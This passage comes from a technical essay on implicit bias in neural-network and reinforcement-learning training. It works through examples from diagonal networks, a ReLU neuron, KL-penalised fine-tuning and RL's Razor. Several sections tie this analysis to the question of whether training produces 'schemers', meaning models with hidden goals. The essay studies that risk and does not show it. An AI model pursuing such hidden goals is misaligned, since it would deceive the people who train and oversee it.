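| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

The top row matches the perfect model with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 2). The bottom row is close to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. Models with a small sum of absolute values tend to have many coefficients at or near zero, which helps when only a few inputs matter. If r of d inputs matter and α is very small, the number of examples the network needs to generalise grows like r log d. With a large α it grows like d, which can be far more.

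In this model, a developer can choose the extra criterion by setting the size of the starting weights, α, without changing the data or the loss. A moderately large α brings training very close to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, but getting equally close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small α. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experimenters had trouble demonstrating the small-start behaviour.

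### Fixed and changing kernels

When α is large, the tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another, stays nearly fixed during training. A network with a fixed kernel behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. As in linear regression, training therefore ends at the function that fits the data and is nearest to the initial function, with distance defined by the kernel. Because the kernel is fixed, a researcher could compute the whole criterion before training starts. Woodworth and colleagues note that very wide networks can behave this way too.

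When α is small, the kernel changes as the network learns, and no distance based on a fixed kernel gives the right answer. But the formula for Q shows that a regularisation function still exists, so a changing kernel does not by itself rule one out.

The problem is more serious when the change depends on the route training takes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, study when gradient descent with infinitely small steps amounts to mirror descent. They point out that this fails if training from a single start could reach two sets of weights that compute the same function but respond differently to the next update. When their conditions hold, the criterion depends only on the starting weights and how the network is built, not on the loss.

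Training with very small steps can't reach both of the four-weight networks in the previous section from the same starting weights, so they aren't a counterexample, even though they compute the same function and learn differently. Call the two weights in a pair u and v. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so u² and v² change by the same amount and the difference u² − v² stays constant. In the original network, this difference is 0 for the first pair and about −15.94 or 15.94 for the second, depending on which weight we call u. In the swapped network, the first pair has the nonzero difference and the second has 0.

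Because this difference is constant, the regularisation function can still be written. The factor u² + v² determines how fast a pair's coefficient c = u × v changes, and it equals √(δ² + 4c²), where δ is the constant difference. So this factor depends only on c and δ, and the starting weights fix δ. The resulting criterion correctly gives the final coefficients worked out earlier for both networks. It differs between the networks, though, because δ depends on how each network stores its function.

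The training of deeper networks often can't be described as mirror descent. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies weaker conditions, under which the path of the function depends only on the function and the initial weights. A researcher could then follow training without tracking every weight, but there might be no formula for the endpoint.

### Finite steps

Most of these results assume infinitely small steps, while real training takes finite ones. This doesn't affect linear regression, but Gunasekar and colleagues show that step size can change the solution reached by other methods, such as natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights.

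Suppose the rescaling multiplies each weight's step by the weight itself, and training starts at (1, 1) on the same example. With very small steps, training ends at about (1.351, 1.825). Suppose instead that the first step uses a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 2, so this step moves the weights to (1.2, 1.4), and if all later steps are very small, training ends at about (1.367, 1.817). Both endpoints fit the data perfectly, and they differ only because of the larger first step.

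Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study finite steps in networks like those of Woodworth and colleagues, but with any number of layers. They prove that training converges if the steps are small enough, and that the endpoint still minimises a function of the same form. But that function now includes a correction that depends on the step sizes and the whole path the weights have taken, so finding it exactly requires knowing the training run as well as the starting weights. The starting weights alone give a good approximation when steps are small, because the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the step size.

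### Two views of one problem

Where a regularisation function exists, we can make precise Evan Hubinger's remark to Carlsmith that asking for the most reward at a fixed bias and asking for the best bias at a fixed loss are two views of one problem. Write r for a model's reward and B for its penalty under the biases, so that training favours a low B. Both questions are connected to a combined score,

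r − λB

where λ says how much reward a unit of penalty is worth. Mathematicians call this a Lagrangian. Suppose that model M has the highest combined score for some positive λ. No model with the same penalty or less can earn more reward than M, because it would then have a higher combined score. For the same reason, no model that earns at least as much reward can have a lower penalty. So M is the answer to both questions.

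Linear regression with a penalty for large weights is an example. With λ = 1, the solution is (0.83, 1.67). Any weights with a lower loss are farther from (0, 0), and any weights closer to (0, 0) have a higher loss.

However, Hubinger's condition that one must "get the constants right" is important. The shortest perfect model in the example, (1, 2), has length √5. If we look for the lowest loss among weights of length √5 or less, we get (1, 2). If we allow lengths up to 3, all the models on a stretch of the line tie for zero loss. To know that the limit should be √5, we first have to answer the other question by finding the shortest perfect model, so comparing rewards is no shortcut when many models tie.

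A model with the highest combined score is the answer to both questions, but a model can be the answer to both without having the highest combined score for any λ. Take three models with rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The middle model earns the most reward if the penalty can be at most 6, and has the lowest penalty if the reward must be at least 3. But its combined score is 4 − 5λ, which is higher than the first model's only if λ is below 0.8 and higher than the third's only if λ is above 1.2.

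This can't happen in a convex problem, where blending two models gives at least the average of their rewards and at most the average of their penalties. A half-and-half blend of the first and third models would have a reward of at least 5 and a penalty of at most 5, so it would beat the middle model. Linear regression is convex, but neural networks generally aren't, because averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a bad one. Gradient descent on a non-convex problem can also stop at a model that is better only than those close to it, and that model may not be the answer to either question.

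Carlsmith further doubted the remark because he thought the contributors-to-reward approach might be best understood as setting inductive biases aside altogether, in which case it would not be a second view of the same problem. The duality also assumes that there is some B that training keeps low, which is false for some very small networks.

### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a network with one neuron. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the output always rose with the total, training would end at the perfect model nearest its start, as in linear regression. That result does not carry over to a ReLU because its output stays at zero for all negative totals.

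Their example has three weights, which all start at zero, and three training examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

γ can be any positive number. To fit the first two examples, w₁ must be 5 and w₂ must be −1. The third example then requires γ × (−1 + w₃) to be zero or less, so w₃ can be any number up to 1. The perfect models are therefore the same for every positive γ, and the shortest of them is (5, −1, 0).

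Vardi and Shamir prove that training with infinitely small steps doesn't end there. The third weight ends near −0.04 when γ is 1, −0.11 when γ is 2, and −0.21 when γ is 5.

Early in training, the first two examples push w₂ up, although it has to end at −1. While w₂ is positive, the neuron gives a positive output on the third example, where the target is zero. The error on that example pushes both w₂ and w₃ down. Once w₂ falls far enough that the total for the third example drops below zero, the neuron outputs exactly zero, so the example stops contributing to the gradient and w₃ stays where it is. A larger γ makes the downward push stronger while it lasts, so w₃ ends up lower.

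Suppose that some regularisation function R explained all these outcomes. When γ is 1, training ends with w₃ near −0.04, so no perfect model can have a lower R than this one. The endpoint for γ = 2 is also a perfect model, so its R can't be lower. By the same reasoning, R can't be lower at the endpoint for γ = 1 than at the endpoint for γ = 2, so the two values must be equal. R must also have this value at the endpoint for γ = 5 and at (5, −1, 0), where training ends if γ is 0 and the third example has no effect.

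So far, this only shows that R is equal at a few points. Vardi and Shamir extend the result in three steps:

- Rotating all the inputs rotates the whole training path with them, and multiplying the targets by a positive number stretches it. The same argument therefore applies to weights of every direction and length. Starting from any set of weights, a sideways move of the right size leaves R unchanged.
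- Two nearby sets of weights with the same length can reach a common point by such moves, so they have the same R. It follows that R can depend only on length.
- Each sideways move makes the weights slightly longer. With the shift for γ = 5, the increase is a little under 0.1%, so about 800 moves double the length, and further moves can make the weights as long as we like. Since R never goes down as the weights get longer, it must have the same value at every length in between.

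R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at zero, and a constant function can't say which model training will choose.

This is a more serious difficulty for the split than the need to know the starting weights. Changing γ doesn't alter which models are perfect, but it does alter how badly some imperfect models do. With weights (5, 1, 0), for instance, the model outputs γ on the third example, so its error there is 1 when γ is 1 and 5 when γ is 5. Training passes through imperfect models, and their losses influence which perfect model it reaches. In the mixture of fixed policies described earlier, the losing policy's reward affected how quickly two winners drew apart, but here the imperfect models' losses affect the final result, even if training runs forever.

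### How large the failure is

Vardi and Shamir also prove that if training starts with all weights at zero and reaches zero loss, the final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest zero-loss solution. They show that no training step moves the weights further from any zero-loss solution. The distance from the final weights to the shortest solution is therefore at most that solution's length, which gives the factor of two.

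In their example the approximation is far better than that. When γ is 5, the final weights are only about 0.08% longer than the shortest perfect ones. Predicting that training would find the shortest perfect model would be wrong about w₃ by 0.21 and right about everything else, which is good enough for many purposes. The guarantee is much looser and would allow w₃ to be anywhere between about −8.8 and 1. So the theorem rules out an exact criterion but doesn't show that approximate ones are poor, and how good they are has to be checked case by case.

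In a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trainable output weight v, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between v² and the squared length of the neuron's incoming weights constant. If training starts close to zero, v and that length therefore end up nearly equal in size. Vardi and Shamir conclude that a regularisation function can express this balance but no other preference, such as one for small weights or for weights that are mostly zero. Their conclusion rests partly on simulations in which they ran gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00001 from smaller and smaller starting weights. They assumed that the pattern they saw continues as the starting weights approach zero.

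The result matters for larger networks because a formula that covered all two-layer ReLU networks would also have to cover those with a single hidden neuron, where the formula could express only the balance between layers. The result leaves open whether an approximate rule becomes better or worse as networks grow.

### Networks without a flat part

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* that the problem requires neither the flat part of the ReLU nor starting at exactly zero, where Vardi and Shamir had to choose a slope for the neuron by convention. The problem remains even if the criterion can depend on the starting weights.

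Their argument requires two datasets and two models, P and Q, that each fit both datasets perfectly. Suppose training from the same start ends at P on one dataset and at Q on the other. To select the endpoint in both cases, a criterion would have to rank P above Q for the first dataset and Q above P for the second, which is impossible for a function that doesn't depend on the data.

Zhang and colleagues find such a case in a network with two weights, w and a, that computes a/(1 + e^(−wx)). This function is smooth and has no flat part. Training starts at w = 0.922 and a = 2.868. The first dataset is the input 1 with target 1, and the second is the input 12.307 with target 1.400. The models that fit each dataset perfectly form a curve, and the two curves cross near (w, a) = (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Training on the first dataset reduces both weights and ends at about (0.08, 1.92). In the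 second dataset, the input is so large that changing w hardly affects the output, so training reduces a, leaves w almost unchanged, and ends at about (0.92, 1.40).

The ranking of two perfect models thus depends on the data even in a smooth network with a single neuron. The two endpoints are also far apart here, unlike those in the ReLU example.

Zhang and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which several datasets lead training from the same start to the same endpoint, but from different directions. Any smooth criterion must then have zero slope at that endpoint. This rules out strongly convex criteria, such as squared distance, which curve upwards in every direction. The argument extends to two-layer networks with many neurons, but only when they are trained on a single example. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know how to extend it to more layers or more examples.

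These results show that having a regularisation function is a special property, which we have to establish for each kind of network and can't assume just because training ends at some solution. They don't show that every network lacks one, since linear regression and the diagonal networks each have one.

### Criteria that depend on the data

If the criterion may also depend on the data, writing one becomes too easy. Vardi and Shamir point out that one can define a function that equals 0 for whatever weights training returns on a given dataset and 1 for all others. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, the squared distance from the point where training ends. Both functions fit every outcome, but computing either of them requires running the training first.

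The claim that training selects for reward plus some extra criteria is true of any training process if the criteria can be anything. Nobody could refute it, and it would not help anyone predict whether training will produce a schemer. The claim has content only if we restrict the criteria. We might require that they not depend on the data, that we can compute them without training the network, or that they take a simple form.

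Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for weaker criteria, which hold only approximately or depend on the data in some simple way. In their example, a criterion that included γ might work well, since a larger γ always pushed w₃ further down in the cases they tried. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a function that ignores the data may capture part of the bias, or that several functions may be needed. The argument about schemers needs only a rough criterion. If training strongly favoured simple goals, an error of a few per cent in our measure of simplicity would rarely change which kind of model we should expect.

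### Larger networks and other losses

The impossibility proofs all concern tiny networks trained on supervised data with squared error. Some results for other losses are more favourable to separating reward from the other criteria. Suppose a linear model sorts examples into two categories and the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. If the model can sort every example correctly, the weights keep growing, because scaling them up always reduces the loss further. But Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the direction of the weights converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two categories. Gunasekar and colleagues extend this to a wider family of training methods.

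The direction settles slowly, however. According to Zhao, the weights grow like the logarithm of the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles their length. A real training run may stop long before the limit describes it well. Gunasekar and colleagues also find that with AdaGrad, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the outcome depends on the starting conditions and the step size even with this kind of loss.

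Even for linear networks, the extra criterion can be hard to write as a function once the weights form full matrices. Researchers had conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, started near zero, would find the perfect solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute values. The conjecture holds when the matrices are diagonal but is false in general. Zhao notes that training sometimes finds a solution with lower rank (fewer independent rows) than the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

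Recent work has made the positive results more realistic, but they are still far from covering language models. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut replace infinitely small steps with finite ones, but their networks are still linear and diagonal. Zhao's list of open problems includes finding criteria that predict well for neural networks, account for their architecture and still hold when details of training change.

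In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers determine which data it learns from, and none of these theorems covers that case. Reinforcement learning may still be easier to analyse in one respect, because developers often write a criterion into the objective themselves, as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

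## Reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model

Developers who use reinforcement learning on a language model usually start from a pretrained model, which already gives some answers far more often than others. They often penalise the policy for moving away from that model. With this penalty, a short formula gives the best policy, with reward and the starting policy as separate factors. According to a 2025 theorem, training without the penalty still ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that earn full reward. A calculation with three possible answers shows that this result depends on the update rule.

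### Reward minus a penalty

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, KL(π‖π₀) is the sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero if the two policies are identical. Training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets how much reward a given amount of movement has to bring in. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty is essential. Without it, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text, so training tends to destroy the fluency and variety that the model learned in pretraining.

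To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move helps, so a little extra probability must be worth the same for every answer. It is worth r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out this derivation and shows that the optimum is unique. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as evidence.

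Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two answers are right and earn 1, the third is wrong and earns 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β), which is about 7.39 for the right answers and 1 for the wrong one, gives weights of 4.43, 2.22 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total gives new probabilities of 65.7%, 32.8% and 1.5%.

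For any two answers a and b, the formula implies

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Reward multiplies the odds of a right answer against the wrong one by 7.39. It doesn't change the odds between the two right answers, so the starting policy alone sets their 2:1 ratio, which stays the same for any β. With β = 2, the final probabilities would be 62.5%, 31.2% and 6.3%, and as β shrinks to zero they approach 66.7%, 33.3% and 0%.

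The penalty can outweigh a gain in reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that every policy's score is below the best score by β times its KL divergence from π*. In the example, the best score is about 0.955 and the untrained model scores 0.9. A model that always gives the first answer earns full reward but scores only about 0.745.

The starting policy's influence depends on how close the rewards are to an exact tie. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments with β from 0.001 to 0.3. At β = 0.001, if the second answer earned 0.01 more than the first, its odds would rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model would give it about 11,000 times as often as the first. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β, the optimum puts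 nearly all its probability on that strategy. The theorem doesn't apply to an exact tie, where no strategy leads.

A large β gives the starting policy more influence, but how much this hurts performance depends on the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a small language model trained with β = 0.3 on the PantryPlan task kept the starting model's wide variety of solutions, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the success rate with the same β was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that instead rehearsed earlier solutions.

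Some developers also update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with a recent copy of the model, because the penalty had begun to block progress. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages with β = 0.5 would have the same effect as one with β = 0.25. The wrong answer's probability would fall to 0.2%, and the ratio between the right answers' probabilities would still be 2:1.

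All of this describes the best of all possible policies. A real network may not be able to represent that policy, and Fan notes that PPO and GRPO optimise only approximations of the objective.

### Exchanging reward for starting probability

Different combinations of reward and starting policy can produce the same optimum, even though the formula has a separate term for each. Doubling an answer's starting weight has the same effect on the optimum as adding β × ln 2 to its reward, because exp((r + β ln 2)/β) = 2 × exp(r/β). When β = 0.5, the amount added is about 0.35.

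| Starting probabilities | Rewards | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1, 1, 0 | 65.7%, 32.8%, 1.5% |
| 33.3% each | 0.74, 0.40, −1.15 | 65.7%, 32.8%, 1.5% |
| 46.2%, 46.2%, 7.7% (second weight doubled) | 1, 1, 0 | 49.4%, 49.4%, 1.1% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1, 1.35, 0 | 49.4%, 49.4%, 1.1% |

In the second row, the rewards alone have the effect that the starting policy and the rewards have together in the first. This is always possible because −KL(π‖π₀) equals the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out it is, plus the average of log π₀(y) over answers drawn from π. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes this identity. The objective is therefore the average of r(y) + β log π₀(y), plus β times the entropy. Reward and the starting policy enter only through that sum, so we can move any amount from one to the other without changing the objective.

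*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a related correspondence, in which every policy defines a reward equal to the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the tokens of an answer. With β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, the best policy for this reward is the policy that defined it.

The exchange makes it hard to infer a reward from behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that lead to the same policy when the objective includes an entropy bonus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a change called potential-based shaping, apart from situations that never arise under the best policy.

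Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. A designer might use this bonus to encourage an agent to approach a goal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (2003), Eric Wiewiora proved that adding the bonus in Q-learning has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state.

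Suppose γ is 0.9, state A has potential 2 and state B has potential 5, and an agent moves from A to B without earning any ordinary reward. An agent that gets the shaping bonus and starts with every estimate at zero receives 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its estimate was 2.5 too low. An agent without the bonus, whose estimates start at 2 in A and 5 in B, compares 0.9 × 5 with 2 and also finds an error of 2.5, so both make the same correction. If they have the same experiences, their estimates for a state always differ by its potential, and they behave alike as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state.

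Wiewiora's exchange holds at every step of learning, and shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. Changing the reward or the starting weight of an answer does change the best policy, and the exchange between them guarantees only that both versions have the same optimum. During training, the pretrained model is both the reference for the penalty and the first source of answers. Doubling the starting weight of a rare answer makes the model try it more often from the beginning, while a reward bonus has no effect until the model first tries that answer. Two runs with the same optimum may therefore differ if they stop early.

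A developer can still measure the effect of each factor, since the reward and the pretrained model are both known. Raising the wrong answer's reward from 0 to 1, with the same starting policy, returns the best policy to 60%, 30% and 10%. Swapping the two right answers' starting probabilities, with the same rewards, swaps their final probabilities. The effects add on a logarithmic scale, because the log odds between two answers are their starting log odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. But there is no unique way to say how much of the final policy comes from the reward and how much from the starting policy.

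### Training without a penalty

Many developers leave the penalty out. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting policy even without it. Their theorem states that, for rewards of either 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always earn the reward. This would be the counterpart, for probabilities, of linear regression ending at the nearest weights that fit the data perfectly.

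The proof treats training as two alternating steps:

- Draw answers from the current policy and keep only the right ones. For a policy that gives right answers with total probability P, this produces the closest distribution that is always right, at a KL divergence of −log P.
- Fit the model to the distribution of answers that were kept, as closely as the model allows.

In the three-answer example, discarding the wrong answer leaves the other two with probabilities of 66.7% and 33.3%. If the model fits these probabilities exactly, training finishes after one round, at the policy that the penalised formula approaches as β shrinks to zero.

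The theorem assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, and that some policy in it always earns the reward. The last two assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result has to be about a limit. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, which may stop training from reaching the closest policy exactly.

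### The three answers under two update rules

Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't complete the second step. It takes a single gradient step towards the fitted distribution and then draws new answers, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*. Whether this matters depends on how the gradient step changes the probabilities.

Natural policy gradient measures a step's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. In the example, it raises the scores of both right answers equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2:1. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result for agents that choose freely in each of finitely many states. With infinitely small steps, the policy after training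 for time t is exactly the best policy under a penalty with β = 1/t, and training ends at the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. In the example, stopping at time 2 gives probabilities of 65.7%, 32.8% and 1.5%.

Stopping early can therefore replace a penalty. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty produced no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL divergence.

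Plain gradient training behaves differently. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the scores that softmax turns into the probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, and let w be the current probability of the wrong answer. The gradient for each score is its answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Both right answers earn a reward of 1 and the average is 1 − w, so s₁ rises at the rate π₁ × w and s₂ at the rate π₂ × w. At the start, s₁ rises twice as fast as s₂ because the first answer is twice as likely.

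The quantity exp(−s₁) falls at the rate exp(−s₁) × π₁ × w. Because π₁ is exp(s₁) divided by the sum of all three exponentials, this rate is just w divided by that sum. The rate for exp(−s₂) is the same, so

exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

never changes. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, it stays at 1/0.6 − 1/0.3, or about −1.67. The sum of the three scores doesn't change either, and together these two facts determine the split at every stage:

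| Probability of the wrong answer | Right answers, natural gradient | Right answers, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% |
| 1% | 66% and 33% | 79% and 20% |
| 0.1% | 66.6% and 33.3% | 91% and 9% |
| 0.01% | 66.7% and 33.3% | 97% and 3% |
| 0% (limit) | 66.7% and 33.3% | 100% and 0% |

As the wrong answer's probability goes to zero, s₁ grows without limit, so exp(−s₁) goes to zero and exp(−s₂) must approach 1.67. So s₂ stops rising, and the first answer's probability approaches 1. The final policy has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the starting policy, compared with 0.11 for the closest perfect policy.

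The example is consistent with the theorem because it violates the condition on errors. At each step, the fitting error is at least as large as the remaining probability of the wrong answer. Under plain gradient training, that probability shrinks roughly like one divided by the number of steps, so the errors add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. But we can't assume the theorem covers ordinary policy gradient training, even for a policy with only three scores.

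Both methods start from the same probabilities and use the same rewards, but they turn reward into policy changes differently. That difference alone changes which right answer survives. "Closest to the start" is therefore a criterion that comes from particular update rules, not from reward and the starting policy alone, as with the finite steps and rescaled networks discussed earlier.

The result also depends on how often training draws new answers. Wang and colleagues study a version that takes many gradient steps before drawing again, which brings it closer to a full fit and so, in the example, to a 2:1 split. They also prove that, in problems with one best answer, training can get stuck for a long time if that answer starts out rare, and that drawing new answers less often can avoid the delay. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example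 of such a delay. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training came close to the best policy within about 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000.

### Chance and the loss of variety

The calculation so far uses average gradients, but real training samples a limited number of answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how this adds to the drift. As in the mixture of fixed policies, the more likely of two right answers pulls further ahead, here because it appears more often in the sample. In a small simulation with three right answers and no penalty, nearly all the probability ended up on the answer that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, one still came to dominate, and which one it was depended on chance.

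An answer that becomes rare is unlikely to become common again. If a model gives it 1% of the time and training draws eight answers per question, the answer appears in only about 8% of those sets of eight.

Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty for uneven probabilities among right answers. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy under this penalty would give the answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, whatever the starting policy. On mathematics benchmarks, their method increased the variety of equations in right answers by up to 45%, while success on a single attempt stayed competitive. Developers can therefore replace the criterion that decides between tied answers without changing which answers count as right.

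Training can also reduce variety when the options are not tied on reward. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several common methods without a KL penalty eliminate rare lines of reasoning, even ones that some hard problems require. In the paper's model, a rare line of reasoning is also right on fewer problems, so it earns less reward on average. Reward can therefore account for much of the loss, and a KL penalty helps by limiting reward's influence.

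### What Shenfeld and colleagues found in experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. Some models learned by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised learning from examples. With reinforcement learning, scores on older tasks stayed nearly the same while the new skill improved. Models trained by supervised learning reached similar skill on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities, especially when the new task was mathematics.

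To study the cause, the researchers built a small task with many tied solutions. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of this it forgot. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

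These figures use KL(π₀‖π), while the theorem concerns KL(π‖π₀). In the digit task, KL(π‖π₀) did almost as well, at 93%. When a model can represent any distribution, the same perfect policy is closest in both directions.

In another test, the researchers calculated, for each image, the closest distribution that always gives a right answer, and used it to label examples for supervised learning. The network trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that closeness matters more than the training method. It also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the closest solution, since otherwise training on labels from that solution would have been unlikely to do better.

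In the three-answer example, reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting policy without finding the closest policy for its success rate. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the closest policy for any given success rate, so policies can be compared before training is complete. At 99% success, the closest policy gives the three answers 66%, 33% and 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.07 from the start. Plain gradient training gives 79%, 20% and 1%, at about 0.11. If supervised training on a dataset containing only the second answer led to 0%, 99% and 1%, the divergence would be about 1.16. An experiment comparing reinforcement learning with this kind of supervised learning would find a large difference in closeness, even though the theorem's exact claim is false for plain gradient training.

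### Replies to RL's Razor

Later papers mostly agree that training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting, but disagree about how much. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a method that learned only from the model's own right answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers wasn't the reason GRPO forgot little. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers, rather than to a KL penalty or the way an algorithm calculates advantages. Supervised learning on answers the model generated afresh for each pass through the data also reduced forgetting substantially.

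However, using answers only from the initial model was not enough. The explanation in *RL's Razor* does not easily account for this, because the initial model's right answers are samples from exactly the distribution that is closest according to the theorem. A limited set of samples may represent that distribution poorly, but the result suggests that something besides closeness in the idealised sense also matters.

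*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimising KL(π‖target) preserves old behaviour when the target explicitly includes it. A reward for a new task usually includes no such target for old tasks. In experiments on summarising text, Swamy and colleagues found evidence that better regularisation towards the starting policy does not fully explain why reinforcement learning works better than training directly on a fixed set of human preferences.

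The strongest challenge comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), which reports severe forgetting across reinforcement learning methods when models that handle images and text learn a series of tasks. The usual penalty measures how much the model's answers change on the current task, but forgetting depends on how much they change on the old task, and a small change on one doesn't guarantee a small change on the other. The same gap affects any prediction about behaviour outside training, because even where reinforcement learning does pick the closest policy, that policy is closest only on the training prompts.

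## How much the trained model depends on the path training took

In the example with three possible answers, two update rules started with the same policy and the same rewards but ended at different policies. The final weights of the single ReLU neuron depended on the errors it made during training. Both examples are tiny, so experiments are needed to show how much such details matter in networks large enough to be useful.

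A forum post that set out this question for alignment researchers in 2022 defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. The post treats it as a cluster of properties that probably go together, though this is a guess. Four of them bear on whether reward can be separated from the other criteria:

- Variation between runs is how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes.
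- Sensitivity to early changes is how much a small intervention near the start of training alters the final model.
- Survival of early circuits is whether the parts of a network that form first stay in place or later parts replace them.
- A closed-form inductive bias exists if someone could inspect two networks that both solve the task and tell which one training is more likely to produce.

A simple closed form would count each network's connections and predict that training will select the network with fewer. A closed form could also be more complicated, such as a mixture of penalties for size and depth. Without a closed form, predicting the trained model would require a rule for which circuits appear in the first tenth of training, then another rule for the next tenth that takes those circuits as given, and so on to the end.

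This last property determines whether Carlsmith's extra criteria can be stated without describing the course of training. The argument that schemers have simpler goals is based on comparing finished models. If there is no closed form, that comparison may have little to do with what training produces. We would instead have to ask which motives form first, what they make easier to learn, and whether later training removes them.

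Variation between runs doesn't show whether reward can be separated from the other selection criteria. In linear regression, different starting weights lead to different final weights, but a formula predicts the final weights from any start. The neuron Vardi and Shamir studied always starts at zero and trains without randomness, so every run on the same data is identical. Even so, no useful formula that ignores the data explains where it ends.

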